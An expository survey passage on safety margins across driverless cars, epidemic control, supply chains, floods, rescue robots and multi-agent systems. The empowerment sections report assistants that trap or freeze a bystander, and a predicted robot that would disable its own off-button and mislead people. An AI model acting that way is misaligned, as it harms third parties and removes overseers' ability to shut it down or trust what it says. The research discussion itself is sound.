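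It can also make a machine look too safe. Extreme value theory assumes that crashes are the far end of the same curve as near misses. This is plausible for an attentive driver who sometimes brakes a little late, and occasionally much too late. But a machine that doesn't recognise an overturned lorry as an obstacle may not brake at all, and this can't be predicted from its earlier near misses. Suppose a machine's fitted curve has a location of −3 seconds and a scale of 0.3, which gives a crash chance of 0.0045% per block. If it also hits an undetected obstacle in one block out of 10,000, the true chance is 0.0145%, more than three times as high. A hundred ordinary blocks would probably contain no sign of the difference. People also have failures of this kind, such as falling asleep, but decades of crash records show how often.

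Estimating injuries from dangerous events has a similar problem. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method from the safety standard ISO 21448 that multiplies three probabilities: that the event happens where it could cause harm, that nobody can control the situation, and that the result is severe. Suppose a car sometimes brakes for no reason. If one in 10 of these events happens with another car close behind, one in 20 of those leads to a collision, and one in 50 of the collisions causes a serious injury, there is one serious injury for every 10,000 events. If a new system makes the same mistake mainly in dense traffic, with a car close behind half the time, there is one for every 2,000 events. A limit on unneeded braking based on the old figure would then be five times too lenient.

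An automated system's behaviour partly determines which situations it encounters, so these probabilities can differ between systems. Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to adjust the old values, and they warn that even small changes to a system can alter its behaviour considerably. None of the ten ways to reduce test driving that they examined, including extreme value analysis, can fully replace driving on real roads.

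One response is to calculate a new measure for each system. *PRISMA* (2023) simulates many possible continuations of a traffic situation and counts how many end in a crash. The simulated driver can be a model of a person or of a particular automated system, so the result can reflect how fast that system reacts. It can reflect the system's blind spots only if the model has them too, and developers don't know about the most important ones.

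The operator of a large fleet can use its own records to calculate the conversion from near misses to injury crashes, and check whether it still holds after each software update. A developer with ten new cars has no such record, so it would have to use a conversion from human drivers or a competitor's fleet, and could not tell from near misses alone whether it was wrong.

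## What can be measured during an epidemic, a flood or a supply failure?

A health ministry may face only one severe epidemic in a generation, so it can't check a safety metric against hundreds of events, as the operator of a large vehicle fleet can with crashes. It has to calculate its remaining safety margin from a model. As with a car approaching a lorry, the calculation takes a limit and the strongest possible response, and finds the last moment at which that response would still work. In an epidemic, that moment can come weeks before the hospitals look busy.

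### The last day to act

The standard epidemic model divides the population into a susceptible share $s$, an infected share $i$, and people who have had the disease and can't catch it again. With a transmission rate $b$ and a recovery rate $\gamma$, the shares change as follows:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -b\,s\,i, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = b\,s\,i - \gamma\, i$$

A government can lower $b$ by closing schools or limiting gatherings. It must keep $i$ at or below a cap $i_M$, the infected share at which severe cases would fill every intensive-care bed.

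*Infinite horizon optimal control of a SIR epidemic under an ICU constraint* (Freddi and Goreac, 2023) distinguishes two zones below the cap on infections. In the *no-effort zone*, infections stay below the cap even if the government does nothing. The larger *viable zone*, which is the epidemic's viability kernel, contains every state from which at least one policy keeps infections below the cap.

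Suppose the transmission rate is 0.25 per day and the recovery rate is 0.1 per day, so each infected person initially infects 2.5 others. The strongest measures can halve transmission, and the cap is 2% of the population. At the start, 99% of people are susceptible and 0.01% have the disease.

Infections rise as long as $b\,s$ is greater than $\gamma$. They peak when the susceptible share has fallen to $\gamma/b$, which is 40% without measures and 80% under the strongest ones. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

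$$\frac{di}{ds} = -1 + \frac{\gamma}{b\,s}$$

It follows that $i + s - (\gamma/b)\ln s$ stays constant while $b$ does. On the edge of the viable zone, the strongest measures produce a peak exactly at the cap. If $s^*$ is the susceptible share at that peak, here 0.8, the edge is

$$i = i_M + s^* - s + s^* \ln\frac{s}{s^*} \qquad \text{for } s > s^*$$

Below 80% susceptible, the strongest measures make infections fall at once, so every state under the cap is viable.

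Freddi and Goreac prove that the susceptible share eventually falls below $s^*$ under any policy. Stronger measures before then mean more people recover for each new infection, so using the strongest measures throughout gives the lowest infected share when the susceptible share reaches $s^*$.

With 99% of people susceptible, the edge of the viable zone is at 0.0475% infected, so the epidemic starts inside the zone. Without action, infections grow by about 16% a day. The edge moves up slightly as the susceptible share falls, and the epidemic crosses it on about day 13, with 0.065% of people infected. Infections reach the cap on about day 36. For the 23 days in between, the hospitals can still cope, but no available policy can keep infections below the cap. The no-effort zone doesn't help here because it includes only states in which at most 54% of people are susceptible.

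The formula also gives the height of the peak if the strongest measures begin on a certain day and stay in place until infections fall:

| Strongest measures begin | Infected on that day | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.01% | 1.96% |
| Day 13 | 0.07% | 2.00% |
| Day 20 | 0.19% | 2.08% |
| Day 27 | 0.53% | 2.32% |
| Day 36 | 2.0% | 3.35% |
| Never | – | 22.76% |

Starting a week too late raises the peak by less than 0.1 percentage points, and a few extra beds might be enough to cover the increase. The yes-or-no test has the same result for day 14 and day 36, although day 36 is far worse.

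The last day to act is also much less certain than it looks, because it depends heavily on the effect of the measures, which no government knows to within one percentage point. If the measures cut transmission by 51% instead of 50%, the last day moves from day 13 to day 27. At 49%, even starting on day 0 is too late.

### What it costs to wait for the edge

The policy that Freddi and Goreac call *greedy* imposes no restrictions until the epidemic reaches the edge of the viable zone, and then imposes just enough to keep it inside. In the example, the government applies the strongest measures for about 200 days, then gradually relaxes them over another 200 days while infections stay at the cap. The greedy policy uses the least total restriction of any policy that keeps infections within the cap.

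However, about 70% of the population has caught the disease by the end of the epidemic. Many people could still die with a bed available, even though the policy satisfies the constraint throughout. Freddi and Goreac point out that the greedy policy may no longer be the best when the quantity being minimized also includes infections.

*Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (Melhani, Grüne and colleagues, 2026) also includes deaths, economic losses and the effort of vaccination. It replaces the hard cap with a penalty that is zero while the hospitals have room and grows with the square of the excess. Its simulation of a country of 60 million people starts in the middle of a crisis. The best policy in that simulation imposes the strictest measures first, to bring hospital numbers down, and then reopens the economy step by step.

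The two policies differ largely because they have different objectives. Minimising restrictions subject to a cap favours waiting, while penalising deaths favours early suppression. The penalty can also still guide decisions after the hospitals have overflowed, when the viable zone shows only that the cap has been exceeded. But someone has to decide how much economic loss to accept to prevent a death.

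### Why occupied beds are a late signal

Intensive-care occupancy lags behind infections, so it is a late trigger for action, even though beds are easy to count and the cap is meant to protect them. On day 13 of the example, infections are at about one thirtieth of the cap. If patients need intensive care ten days after becoming infectious, occupancy that day reflects infections on day 3, and fewer than 1% of beds hold patients with the disease.

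A government that waits until half the beds are full acts on about day 41. Nearly 4% of the population is infected by then, and even the strongest measures allow a peak of nearly 5%, more than twice the cap.

*A Scenario-based Model Predictive Control Scheme for Pandemic Response through Non-pharmaceutical Interventions* (Herceg, Dell'Oro and colleagues, 2025) models people passing from infection to diagnosis and then to hospital. Government measures appear only in the equations for new infections, so they affect the number of hospital patients after a delay, once the change has passed through the earlier stages. A limit on hospital patients therefore implies limits on the numbers of diagnosed and infected people.

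Herceg and colleagues calculate these earlier limits for a hospital capacity of 0.2% of the population. If at most 1.88% of people have undetected infections and at most 2.26% have diagnosed ones, suitable measures can keep all three numbers within their limits, even if the model's parameters are off by up to 5%. These measures can cut transmission by up to 75%, which, unlike the halving in the first example, is enough to make infections fall even when everyone is susceptible.

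### Planning for a spread nobody knows exactly

Herceg and colleagues also simulated a government that revises its measures every 14 days. Each of the six parameters could be 5% too low, correct or 5% too high, which gives $3^6 = 729$ scenarios. A controller that planned for all 729 kept hospital numbers below the cap. A standard controller that planned only for the central estimates could reach a point from which no policy would keep hospital numbers below the cap in the worse scenarios.

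This second controller had two versions. One chose a single sequence of measures that had to work in every scenario. The other prepared a separate sequence for each scenario, but all had to begin with the same decision, because the government doesn't yet know which scenario it is in. The second version needed slightly weaker restrictions on average and much weaker ones at the start. Da's planner for overtaking a slow vehicle works in the same way.

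A wider range of uncertainty can remove most of the viable zone. Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara (2018) studied the 2013 dengue outbreak in Cali, Colombia, in *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model*. Mosquitoes carry dengue, so the state consists of the infected shares of people and mosquitoes. The control is insecticide, which raises the mosquitoes' death rate from 3.3% to at most 5% a day. They looked for states from which some spraying strategy would keep human infections under a cap for 60 days, no matter how the infection rates varied within a given range. Many states that were viable with fixed rates were not viable when the rates could vary.

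The size of this effect depends as much on the range of infection rates considered as on dengue itself. The fitted rates were about 0.077 per day for mosquitoes and 0.072 for people, but the middle case allowed rates up to 5 and 25. The rates could also jump from one extreme to the other every day, which Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara acknowledge makes the zone smaller. A health department that planned for such a worst case would judge almost every situation to be beyond control.

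The 60-day horizon has the opposite effect. De Lara and Sepulveda Salcedo (2018), in *Viable Control of an Epidemiological Model*, derived exact results for an unlimited horizon. Every state below the cap is viable if the cap is high enough, only a population with no infections is viable if it is too low, and for caps in between, the viable zone has a curved edge. With the rates fitted to Cali and the heaviest spraying, their formula gives a lowest sustainable cap of about 4% of people infected. The caps in the later study were 0.001% and 0.01%. Spraying can keep infections below these caps for 60 days from many starting points, because a small outbreak under full spraying takes about 200 days to double, but it can't do so forever.

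### Delays, cautious people and neighbouring towns

The basic model assumes that people become infectious as soon as they catch the disease. *Viability and Control of a Delayed SIR Epidemic* (Breda, Della Rossa and Freddi, 2024) adds a delay between infection and infectiousness. Today's numbers then no longer describe the state fully, since recent infections will cause new cases whatever the government does. The delay shrinks both the no-effort zone and the viable zone, and a longer delay never enlarges them, so the government has to act earlier.

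Breda and colleagues used Italian data from autumn 2021 and a delay of six days to compare different infection histories that end at the same current numbers. Keeping infections under the cap took about 6% more total restriction when they had been close to it until recently than when they had been steady. The two cases look the same on a dashboard that shows only the current number of infections.

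People may also protect themselves without orders. *Behavioral-feedback SIR epidemic model* (Alutto, Cianfanelli and colleagues, 2025) divides transmission by $1 + a\,i$, where $i$ is the infected share of the population and $a$ measures how strongly people react, so transmission falls as infections rise. With the rates in the first example, infections can never rise past the 2% cap if $a$ is at least 72.5. At $a = 72.5$, people would cut transmission by 59% on their own when 2% of the population is infected. At $a = 1.5$, which the paper uses in an illustration, they would cut it by only 3%. How much room a government has therefore depends heavily on $a$, which it would have to estimate from past behaviour.

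Alutto and colleagues assume the government can reduce contact to zero, so it can stay within the cap from any starting point below that limit. The edge of the viable zone therefore disappears, leaving only the edge of the no-effort zone. The warning on day 13 thus depended heavily on the assumption that measures can at most halve transmission.

Infections also arrive from elsewhere. Samadi, Butler and Paré (2026), in *Robust Safety-Critical Control of Networked SIR Dynamics*, give each town its own cap and calculate the effort it needs if every neighbour is at its own cap. Effort here means the extra rate at which the town removes infected people from circulation, for example by testing and isolating them. For town $i$ with cap $\bar{x}_i$, the required maximum is

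$$\bar{u}_i \ge (1-\bar{x}_i-r_i)\Big(\beta_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i}\beta_{ij}\frac{\bar{x}_j}{\bar{x}_i}\Big) - \gamma_i$$

where $r_i$ is the share of people already immune, $\beta_{ii}$ is transmission within the town and $\beta_{ij}$ is transmission from town $j$.

Suppose a town caps infections at 2% of its population and nobody is immune. The daily rates are 0.2 for transmission within the town, 0.05 for transmission from one neighbour, and 0.1 for recovery. If the neighbour also has a cap of 2%, the town must be able to remove infected people at a rate of 0.145 per day. If the neighbour has more hospital beds and sets its cap at 6%, the required rate rises by two-thirds, to 0.243, although nothing has changed inside the town.

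### The triggers that governments have used

No government appears to have used the boundary of a viable zone to manage an epidemic. Authorities have used simpler triggers. Cali's health department sets an upper limit on infections, which it calls the endemic canal. In July 2021, Italy set an alert level of 150 cases per 100,000 inhabitants.

A fixed level is easy to explain and check, but how dangerous that level is depends on other conditions. In the first example, an infected share of 0.5% is past the point of no return if 99% of people are susceptible, but if only half are, it is in the no-effort zone, where the government need do nothing.

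If tests found every infection, Italy's level, applied as a weekly count to the first example, would trigger an alert on about day 18. This is five days after the last day to act, and the peak would be 2.05% instead of 2%. If tests found only a quarter of infections, the alert would come on about day 27 and the peak would be 2.3%. With good testing, a simple trigger can do nearly as well as the exact edge. If a government can't tell precisely how much its measures reduce spread, improving its tests would probably help more than refining the formula.

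Choosing the cap on infections is harder than choosing the trigger. For March 2020, Freddi and Goreac divide Italy's target of 14 intensive-care beds per 100,000 people by the 4.5% of cases that were critical, which gives a cap of 0.31% of the population. For autumn 2021, they multiply the alert level of 150 cases per 100,000 people by the 14 days that an infection lasts, which gives 2.1%. This treats 150 as a daily count, but Italy counted cases per week, which would again give a cap of about 0.3%.

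For March 2020, they assume that each case infected three others before the lockdown and that a lockdown could cut transmission by 63%. By their formula, no policy could then have kept the epidemic under the cap unless at least 2% of the population was already immune. Their example starts inside the viable zone, with 94% of people susceptible. A 63% cut would have let infections go on rising at first, but they actually fell during the Italian lockdown, so it probably worked better than assumed.

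### How long a factory can go without a part

Supply planners face a simpler version of the same problem. *Time-to-survive* is how long a company can keep meeting demand after a supplier fails, and *time-to-recover* is how long the supplier needs to get back to normal. Time-to-recover is unrelated to a car's time-to-react, though both are abbreviated TTR.

Suppose a fire destroys a factory that makes car seats. The carmaker has seats for three weeks, and the repair takes eight, so production stops for five weeks. The same subtraction works for every part:

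| Part | Time-to-survive | Time-to-recover | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 3 weeks | 8 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Engine controllers | 12 weeks | 14 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Door seals | 1 week | 10 weeks | 9 weeks |

Door seals are the cheapest part but have the largest gap, which a carmaker that watches only its most expensive suppliers would miss. A car can't be sold without door seals, just as it can't be sold without an engine. Keeping nine more weeks' stock of them costs little.

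The comparison requires a realistic estimate of repair time, but not the probability of a fire, which nobody can estimate well for thousands of suppliers. If the seat factory needs 12 weeks instead of the promised eight, the repair takes 50% longer, but the gap becomes 80% longer. A second supplier that can start after four weeks reduces the gap to one week, unless both suppliers buy their foam from the factory that burned down.

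The answer also depends on what counts as surviving. If the carmaker builds cars at three-eighths of its normal rate, the seats last all eight weeks and the production line never stops, but the company still loses five weeks' worth of cars. The difference matters much more for a hospital that is running out of a drug. If emergencies need only 40% of the usual supply, a three-week stock lasts seven and a half weeks when doctors reserve it for them. This shortens the gap in emergency supply from five weeks to half a week, but patients whose treatment can wait go without the drug.

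### Which flood defences remain possible, and until when

Flood plans cover decades, and the sea may rise faster or slower than planners expect. Planners often begin with the *adaptation tipping point*, the amount of change at which a measure no longer meets its objective. An *adaptation pathway* is a sequence of measures, each taking over before the previous one reaches its tipping point. Planners for the Thames estuary and the Dutch delta have used this approach.

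Imagine a coastal town with three choices:

| Measure | Works until the sea has risen by | At 5 mm a year | At 10 mm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the dyke | 50 cm | 100 years | 50 years |
| Build a storm barrier | 100 cm | 200 years | 100 years |
| Move the houses inland | any amount | no limit | no limit |

The tipping point is a sea level, so the town doesn't have to predict the year the sea will reach it. It can raise the dyke now and track the sea's rise. But a barrier takes 20 years to plan and build, and the sea keeps rising during that time. So the town must start on the barrier once the sea has risen by 40 cm if the rise is slow, or 30 cm if it is fast. As in the epidemic, the trigger has to come well before the limit, and earlier when change is faster.

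Rosenhead's robustness ratio would show that raising the dyke keeps the barrier possible. A pathway also shows how long it stays possible and how much the switch will cost. Suppose the dyke costs £100 million and the barrier £500 million. At 10 mm a year, the town needs the barrier in 50 years. At a discount rate of 3%, £500 million spent then is equivalent to £114 million today, so raising the dyke first costs £214 million, compared with £500 million for building the barrier now.

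This assumes that the site stays empty. If a developer builds houses there, the town will have to buy them for another £200 million, equivalent to £46 million today. Keeping the site free costs £20 million now, so it pays if the chance of needing the barrier in 50 years is above about 44%. If the sea rises slowly and the town won't need the barrier for 100 years, the saving is worth only about £10 million today, so keeping the site free doesn't pay on these figures.

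That answer depends heavily on the discount rate, which makes a harm to people a century from now count for about a twentieth of the same harm today. A town that rejects such discounting for lost homes or lives may keep the site free anyway.

### When a rescue robot should call for help

In a building on fire, the scarce resource is often the rescue crew. Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues (2026), in *FormIDEAble*, consider a robot that finds someone who has fallen. It can ask a nearby survivor to help, who may refuse, or call a professional first responder, who is then unavailable to anyone else. Their program looks for the strategy $\sigma$ that solves

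$$\min_\sigma \; \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{goal reached within budget } B) \ge p$$

The limit can apply to rescue time, as a deadline does, or to the use of responders. A separate predictor estimates how likely each survivor is to help, based on whether the survivor and the victim seem to belong to the same group.

Lestingi and colleagues simulated 4,000 evacuations. In the hardest setting, 800 people had to get out with the help of nine first responders. The robot's strategy called responders less often than a rule of always calling them, with no significant difference in total evacuation time, and it was faster than always asking survivors. The reduction in calls was negligible when the numbers of people and responders varied more widely, so the strategy is useful mainly when responders are scarce.

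A second set of simulations tested what happens when the goal leaves out a priority. A survivor could help one of two victims, a child or another person. A strategy that only minimised time did not reliably rescue the child. When Lestingi and colleagues added the child's priority to the goal, the chance of rescuing the child rose substantially, but the rescue took slightly longer.

In simulations with five survivors and five victims, a robot could make only a limited number of calls to responders, and the deadline was shortened from 50 time units to 40 and then 30. The chance of completing every rescue in time fell with each shorter deadline. At every deadline, the planned strategy had about the same chance as choosing at random, but it called far fewer responders. The responders it didn't call could save someone elsewhere in the building, though the simulations didn't measure that.

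The program also predicted whether help would arrive in time. At least 93% of its positive predictions were correct, and it identified at least 94% of the cases in which help did arrive in time. However, the part that predicts people's willingness to help was trained on 100 runs of the same simulator. Real survivors may behave differently, and the guaranteed probability $p$ holds only if the model describes them correctly. Planning took about 2.25 seconds on average in the most complex cases, which is acceptable for a robot beside a fallen person but far too slow for a car.

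### Escalation scales

In an international crisis, each side's remaining options depend on what the other does. An *escalation scale* ranks actions by severity. In 1965, the American strategist Herman Kahn published a ladder with 44 rungs that ends in all-out nuclear war. Researchers have since had language models play governments in simulated crises and scored their actions on escalation scales.

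Such a score measures how hostile the moves were. It doesn't measure how easily the governments could still back down, and the two can come apart:

| Action | Severity | Can the government undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expelling diplomats | Low | Yes, within weeks |
| Publishing the name of a spy | Low | No |
| Blockading a port | High | It can lift the blockade in a day, but not undo the shortages |
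| Bombing a city | Very high | No |

The most severe actions on the scale are also irreversible, because they kill people. Lower on the scale, an action's severity rank is a poor guide to how easily it can be reversed. A public ultimatum involves no violence, but a leader who has issued one may find it politically impossible to retreat, while a secret threat with the same wording is easier to withdraw.

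Adding up the scores can also give very different games the same total. If a threat counts 4 points and a nuclear strike 60, a game with 15 threats and no violence scores the same as a game with one nuclear strike. Reporting the most severe action separately distinguishes them. To measure the remaining options, researchers would also have to record at each turn which peaceful outcomes both governments could still accept and how long each had to reply. Reply time matters because a government with ten ways to de-escalate but only five minutes to choose may be in more danger than one with two ways and a week.

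## What changes when several agents share the same space?

Three vehicles are in a car park with two exits, and each exit can let out only one vehicle before the barriers close. Each driver alone has two ways out, so the individual counts add up to six options. But in all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of the drivers' choices, at least two vehicles head for the same exit, so no joint plan gets everyone out.

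With two vehicles, two of the four combinations of exits work. With three vehicles, adding a third exit raises each driver's number of options from two to three and the number of joint plans that work from zero to six. Adding or multiplying the individual counts therefore doesn't give the joint count, so an analyst has to check the joint plans of the whole group. Hospitals have the same problem when two ambulance crews see the same single free bed on their screens.

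### What each driver can assume about the others

A good joint plan helps a driver only if the others follow it. Imagine a car between two vans in a single lane, with no room to swerve. All three travel at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. There are 60 metres of free road between the vans, not counting the car's own length. How many of those metres are safe for the car depends on what its driver assumes about the vans:

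| Assumption | Gap needed ahead | Gap needed behind | Safe stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vans cooperate and brake at the same moment as the car | 0 m | 0 m | 60 m |
| The van ahead is hostile, the van behind cooperates | 20 m | 0 m | 40 m |
| Both vans follow known rules | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| Both vans are hostile | – | – | none |

A hostile van ahead brakes as hard as it can without warning, so a driver who takes a second to react needs a 20-metre gap. The rules in the third row also allow sudden braking, and they give the driver of the van behind a second to react, so the car needs 20 metres both in front and behind. If both vans are hostile, the one ahead stops and the one behind doesn't, so no position is safe.

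Two law-abiding drivers leave the car less room than one hostile driver and one who cooperates perfectly. MPrISM assumes that only one other vehicle is uncooperative, so it can miss a crash that takes two slightly imperfect drivers to cause. The rules also affect the size of the safe set. If the rules required the van behind to react within half a second, as an automated van might, the safe stretch would grow from 20 metres to 30.

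### What a shared protocol can guarantee

If every vehicle follows the same rules, a single proof can cover all of them. Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) did this in *Rules of the Road* for cars on a grid of streets with traffic lights. In each time step the cars act in turn, starting with those in front. Each car chooses its preferred action according to a ranked list of priorities. It may take that action only if it hits nothing and leaves every car, itself included, with a safe backup plan of braking as hard as possible until it stops.

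When a lane change conflicts with other cars' intentions, the cars compare tokens, and the one with the most wins. A car gains a token for each step in which it makes no progress and loses all its tokens once it moves forward, so no car keeps losing conflicts forever. A similar rule could decide which driver stays behind in the car park, but it couldn't add a third exit.

The safety proof works one step at a time. If every car has a safe backup plan now, each has at least one permitted action, because it can always brake. Every permitted action leaves all the cars with a safe backup plan in the next step, so the same argument applies again. Therefore, if all the cars start with a safe backup plan and follow the protocol, they never collide. In viability terms, the states in which every car can still stop form a viable set for the whole group.

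Cars that all stopped for ever would also satisfy this theorem, as Cai and colleagues point out. They therefore prove separately that every car reaches its destination, but only in sparse traffic. If $M$ is the number of grid cells in the smallest loop of road, leaving out intersections, the number of cars $N$ on the whole network must satisfy

$$N < M - 1$$

If the smallest loop has 20 cells, the guarantee covers at most 18 cars, even in a large city. With more cars, a loop could fill up, leaving each car waiting for the one ahead. This limit is deliberately cautious. In 300 simulated runs with heavier traffic, the cars neither collided nor got stuck. Progress was slow on some maps, though. After 250 steps, an average of 77% of cars had arrived on a straight road, but only 36% on a grid of small city blocks.

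The proofs assume perfect communication and identical cars, with no pedestrians or cyclists. They also don't cover a driver who ignores the protocol, so they support the third row of the table but not the two rows with hostile vans.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An agent can also protect or expand another agent's options. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to increase the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. The helpers didn't know the leader's goal. In one small grid world, a helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open, which let the leader reach an apple.

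The result depended on how far ahead the helper looked. When the apple was at the end of a narrow corridor, a helper with a short horizon blocked the entrance, because an agent in a dead end has few moves. A helper that looked further ahead and gave enough weight to the future stayed out of the way.

For larger tests, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a measure that is easier to compute, called *immediate choice*, which is the entropy of the leader's next move. In a game of tag, three helpers trained on it protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. This is probably partly because immediate choice gives feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it. But entropy measures how unpredictable the next move is, so a leader heading straight for a goal scores close to zero, and a helper could also raise the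 score by making the leader hesitate.

The helpers had no duty to anyone except the leader. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander who shares the space with the user and the assistant. They measured the bystander's empowerment, the influence of its actions on its future states, and defined *bystander disempowerment* as

$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

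where $J_B$ is the bystander's empowerment added up over a run, with later steps counting slightly less. The reference assistant acts at random. A positive result means that the trained assistant leaves the bystander with less influence than a random one would.

They generated 100 layouts of walls and boxes on a five-by-five grid for each of four kinds of assistant. Some assistants learned to increase the user's empowerment, while others tried to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence:

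| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No assistant had a reason to harm the bystander. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already models the bystander as moving at random, so the assistant gains less by freezing it.

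Whether some of these cases count as disempowerment depends on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant did not move the box. This counts as disempowerment when the baseline is an assistant that acts randomly, because a random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident. It would not count if the baseline were an assistant that does nothing. Choosing a baseline therefore means taking a position on a moral question, whether an assistant owes a trapped bystander any help.

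Training the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment only partly protects the bystander. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum also lets the assistant take one bit of influence from the bystander whenever the user gains more than one bit.

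### Adding up people's power

The rule for combining people's options can determine which plan ranks highest. Suppose an assistant can arrange a shared workshop in three ways, and we count the projects that Ana and Ben could each complete. A person with $n$ options that are certain to succeed has $\log_2 n$ bits of power.

| Arrangement | Ana's options | Ben's options | Sum of bits | Minimum | Inequality-averse score |
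|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for Ana | 64 | 1 | **6.00** | 0 | −1.02 |
| Mostly for Ana | 16 | 2 | 5.00 | 1.00 | **−0.56** |
| Equal | 3 | 3 | 3.17 | **1.58** | −0.67 |

Each rule ranks a different arrangement first. The sum leaves Ben with no choice at all. The minimum takes 13 of Ana's 16 options to give Ben a third. The score in the last column falls between the two. It comes from Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, who propose that an AI system should try to increase human power without knowing what people actually want. They define the power $W_h$ of person $h$ and the combined score $U$ as

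$$W_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(g)^{\zeta}, \qquad U = -\Big(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}\Big)^{\eta}$$

$V_h(g)$ is the probability that the person would achieve goal $g$ if they pursued it, allowing for human error. The exponent $\zeta$ gives more weight to goals the person can achieve reliably. With $\zeta = 2$, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, which makes four outcomes possible at 50% each, is worth 0 bits.

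The parameter $\xi$ controls how strongly the score penalizes inequality. With $\xi = 1$ and options that are certain, each person adds one divided by their number of options to the sum in brackets. Ben's second option therefore changes the sum by a half, while Ana's 64th changes it by about 0.0002. Raising $\xi$ to 2 puts the equal arrangement first, and very high values make the score behave like the minimum. The table uses $\eta = 1$. Higher values of $\eta$ discourage the system from trading people's power now for power later, but they don't change the ranking at any single moment.

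A fixed weight that counts Ben's bits three times would also put the middle arrangement first, but someone would have to decide beforehand that Ben is the one who needs protection. This formula instead gives the most weight to whoever has the fewest options.

Heitzig and Potham chose $\xi = 1$ to protect a person's last choice between two options. If Ana and Ben have two options each, their combined score is −1. If Ben loses one of his, his share of it alone is −1, so no number of extra options for Ana can make up for the loss.

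This protection weakens as soon as a third person is involved. Three people with two options each score −1.5. Leaving Ben with one option and giving the other two people five each raises the score to −1.4, so the system would do it. The successor paper, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, gives the general condition. Gains to $k$ other people who start with one bit each can never outweigh the loss of a person's last bit if

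$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$$

Protecting one person against the combined gains of a million others requires a $\xi$ of about 20. At that value, the formula is almost the same as the minimum, so improvements for anyone but the worst-off barely change the result.

The 2026 paper derives the exponential form from explicit axioms. One requires that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, as long as their positions don't reverse. Another requires that adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing. Under the resulting formula, every additional person with limited power lowers the score, however good their life is. This does no harm while the population is fixed, but a system that could influence how many people are born would score higher if fewer were born. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics in very large settings.

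The evidence so far doesn't test the treatment of inequality, because the robot in the 2025 experiment shared a small grid with only one simulated person. In all five training runs, it fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved aside to let the person through. Heitzig and Potham also predict less welcome behaviour. The robot would usually disable a button that could destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also mislead people about one another if that made their goals easier to reach.

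### When a safe car blocks a fire engine

A driverless car that can't handle a situation may stop in its lane. With a stopping distance of zero, it can't run into anything, but it may block the street for a fire engine behind it. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, use this case to argue that current definitions of safety are too narrow. Emergency services in San Francisco had reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. These cases are evidence of delay and distraction, but none definitively harmed anyone.

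Koopman and Widen also asked what would happen if a disaster cut the power to traffic lights. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses. According to Fortune (2025), some Waymo cars stopped at the dark lights and others stopped in the middle of intersections.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended its service and told the cars to pull over.

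Asking for help when in doubt is a sensible precaution for a single car, but it can cause long waits when every car asks at once. In an invented example, 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and 20 remote workers need three minutes per request. The workers receive 100 requests an hour and can answer 400. If a power cut makes every car ask within the same hour, 600 cars are still waiting at the end of it, and the last of them waits another hour and a half. A test of one car with one attentive helper can't reveal this problem.

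SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's whole fleet in the city at about 1,000. The Voice of San Francisco quotes a city supervisor who cited 1,593 *stoppages* from Waymo's data, so SFCTA's figure probably counts some cars more than once.

At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. In at least one case, emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo's cars do very well in the injury-crash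 figures, but those figures don't include delays to ambulances.

Some of the robotaxis were also blocking one another. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. This is the car park problem again, and here the joint plan includes the order in which the cars leave.

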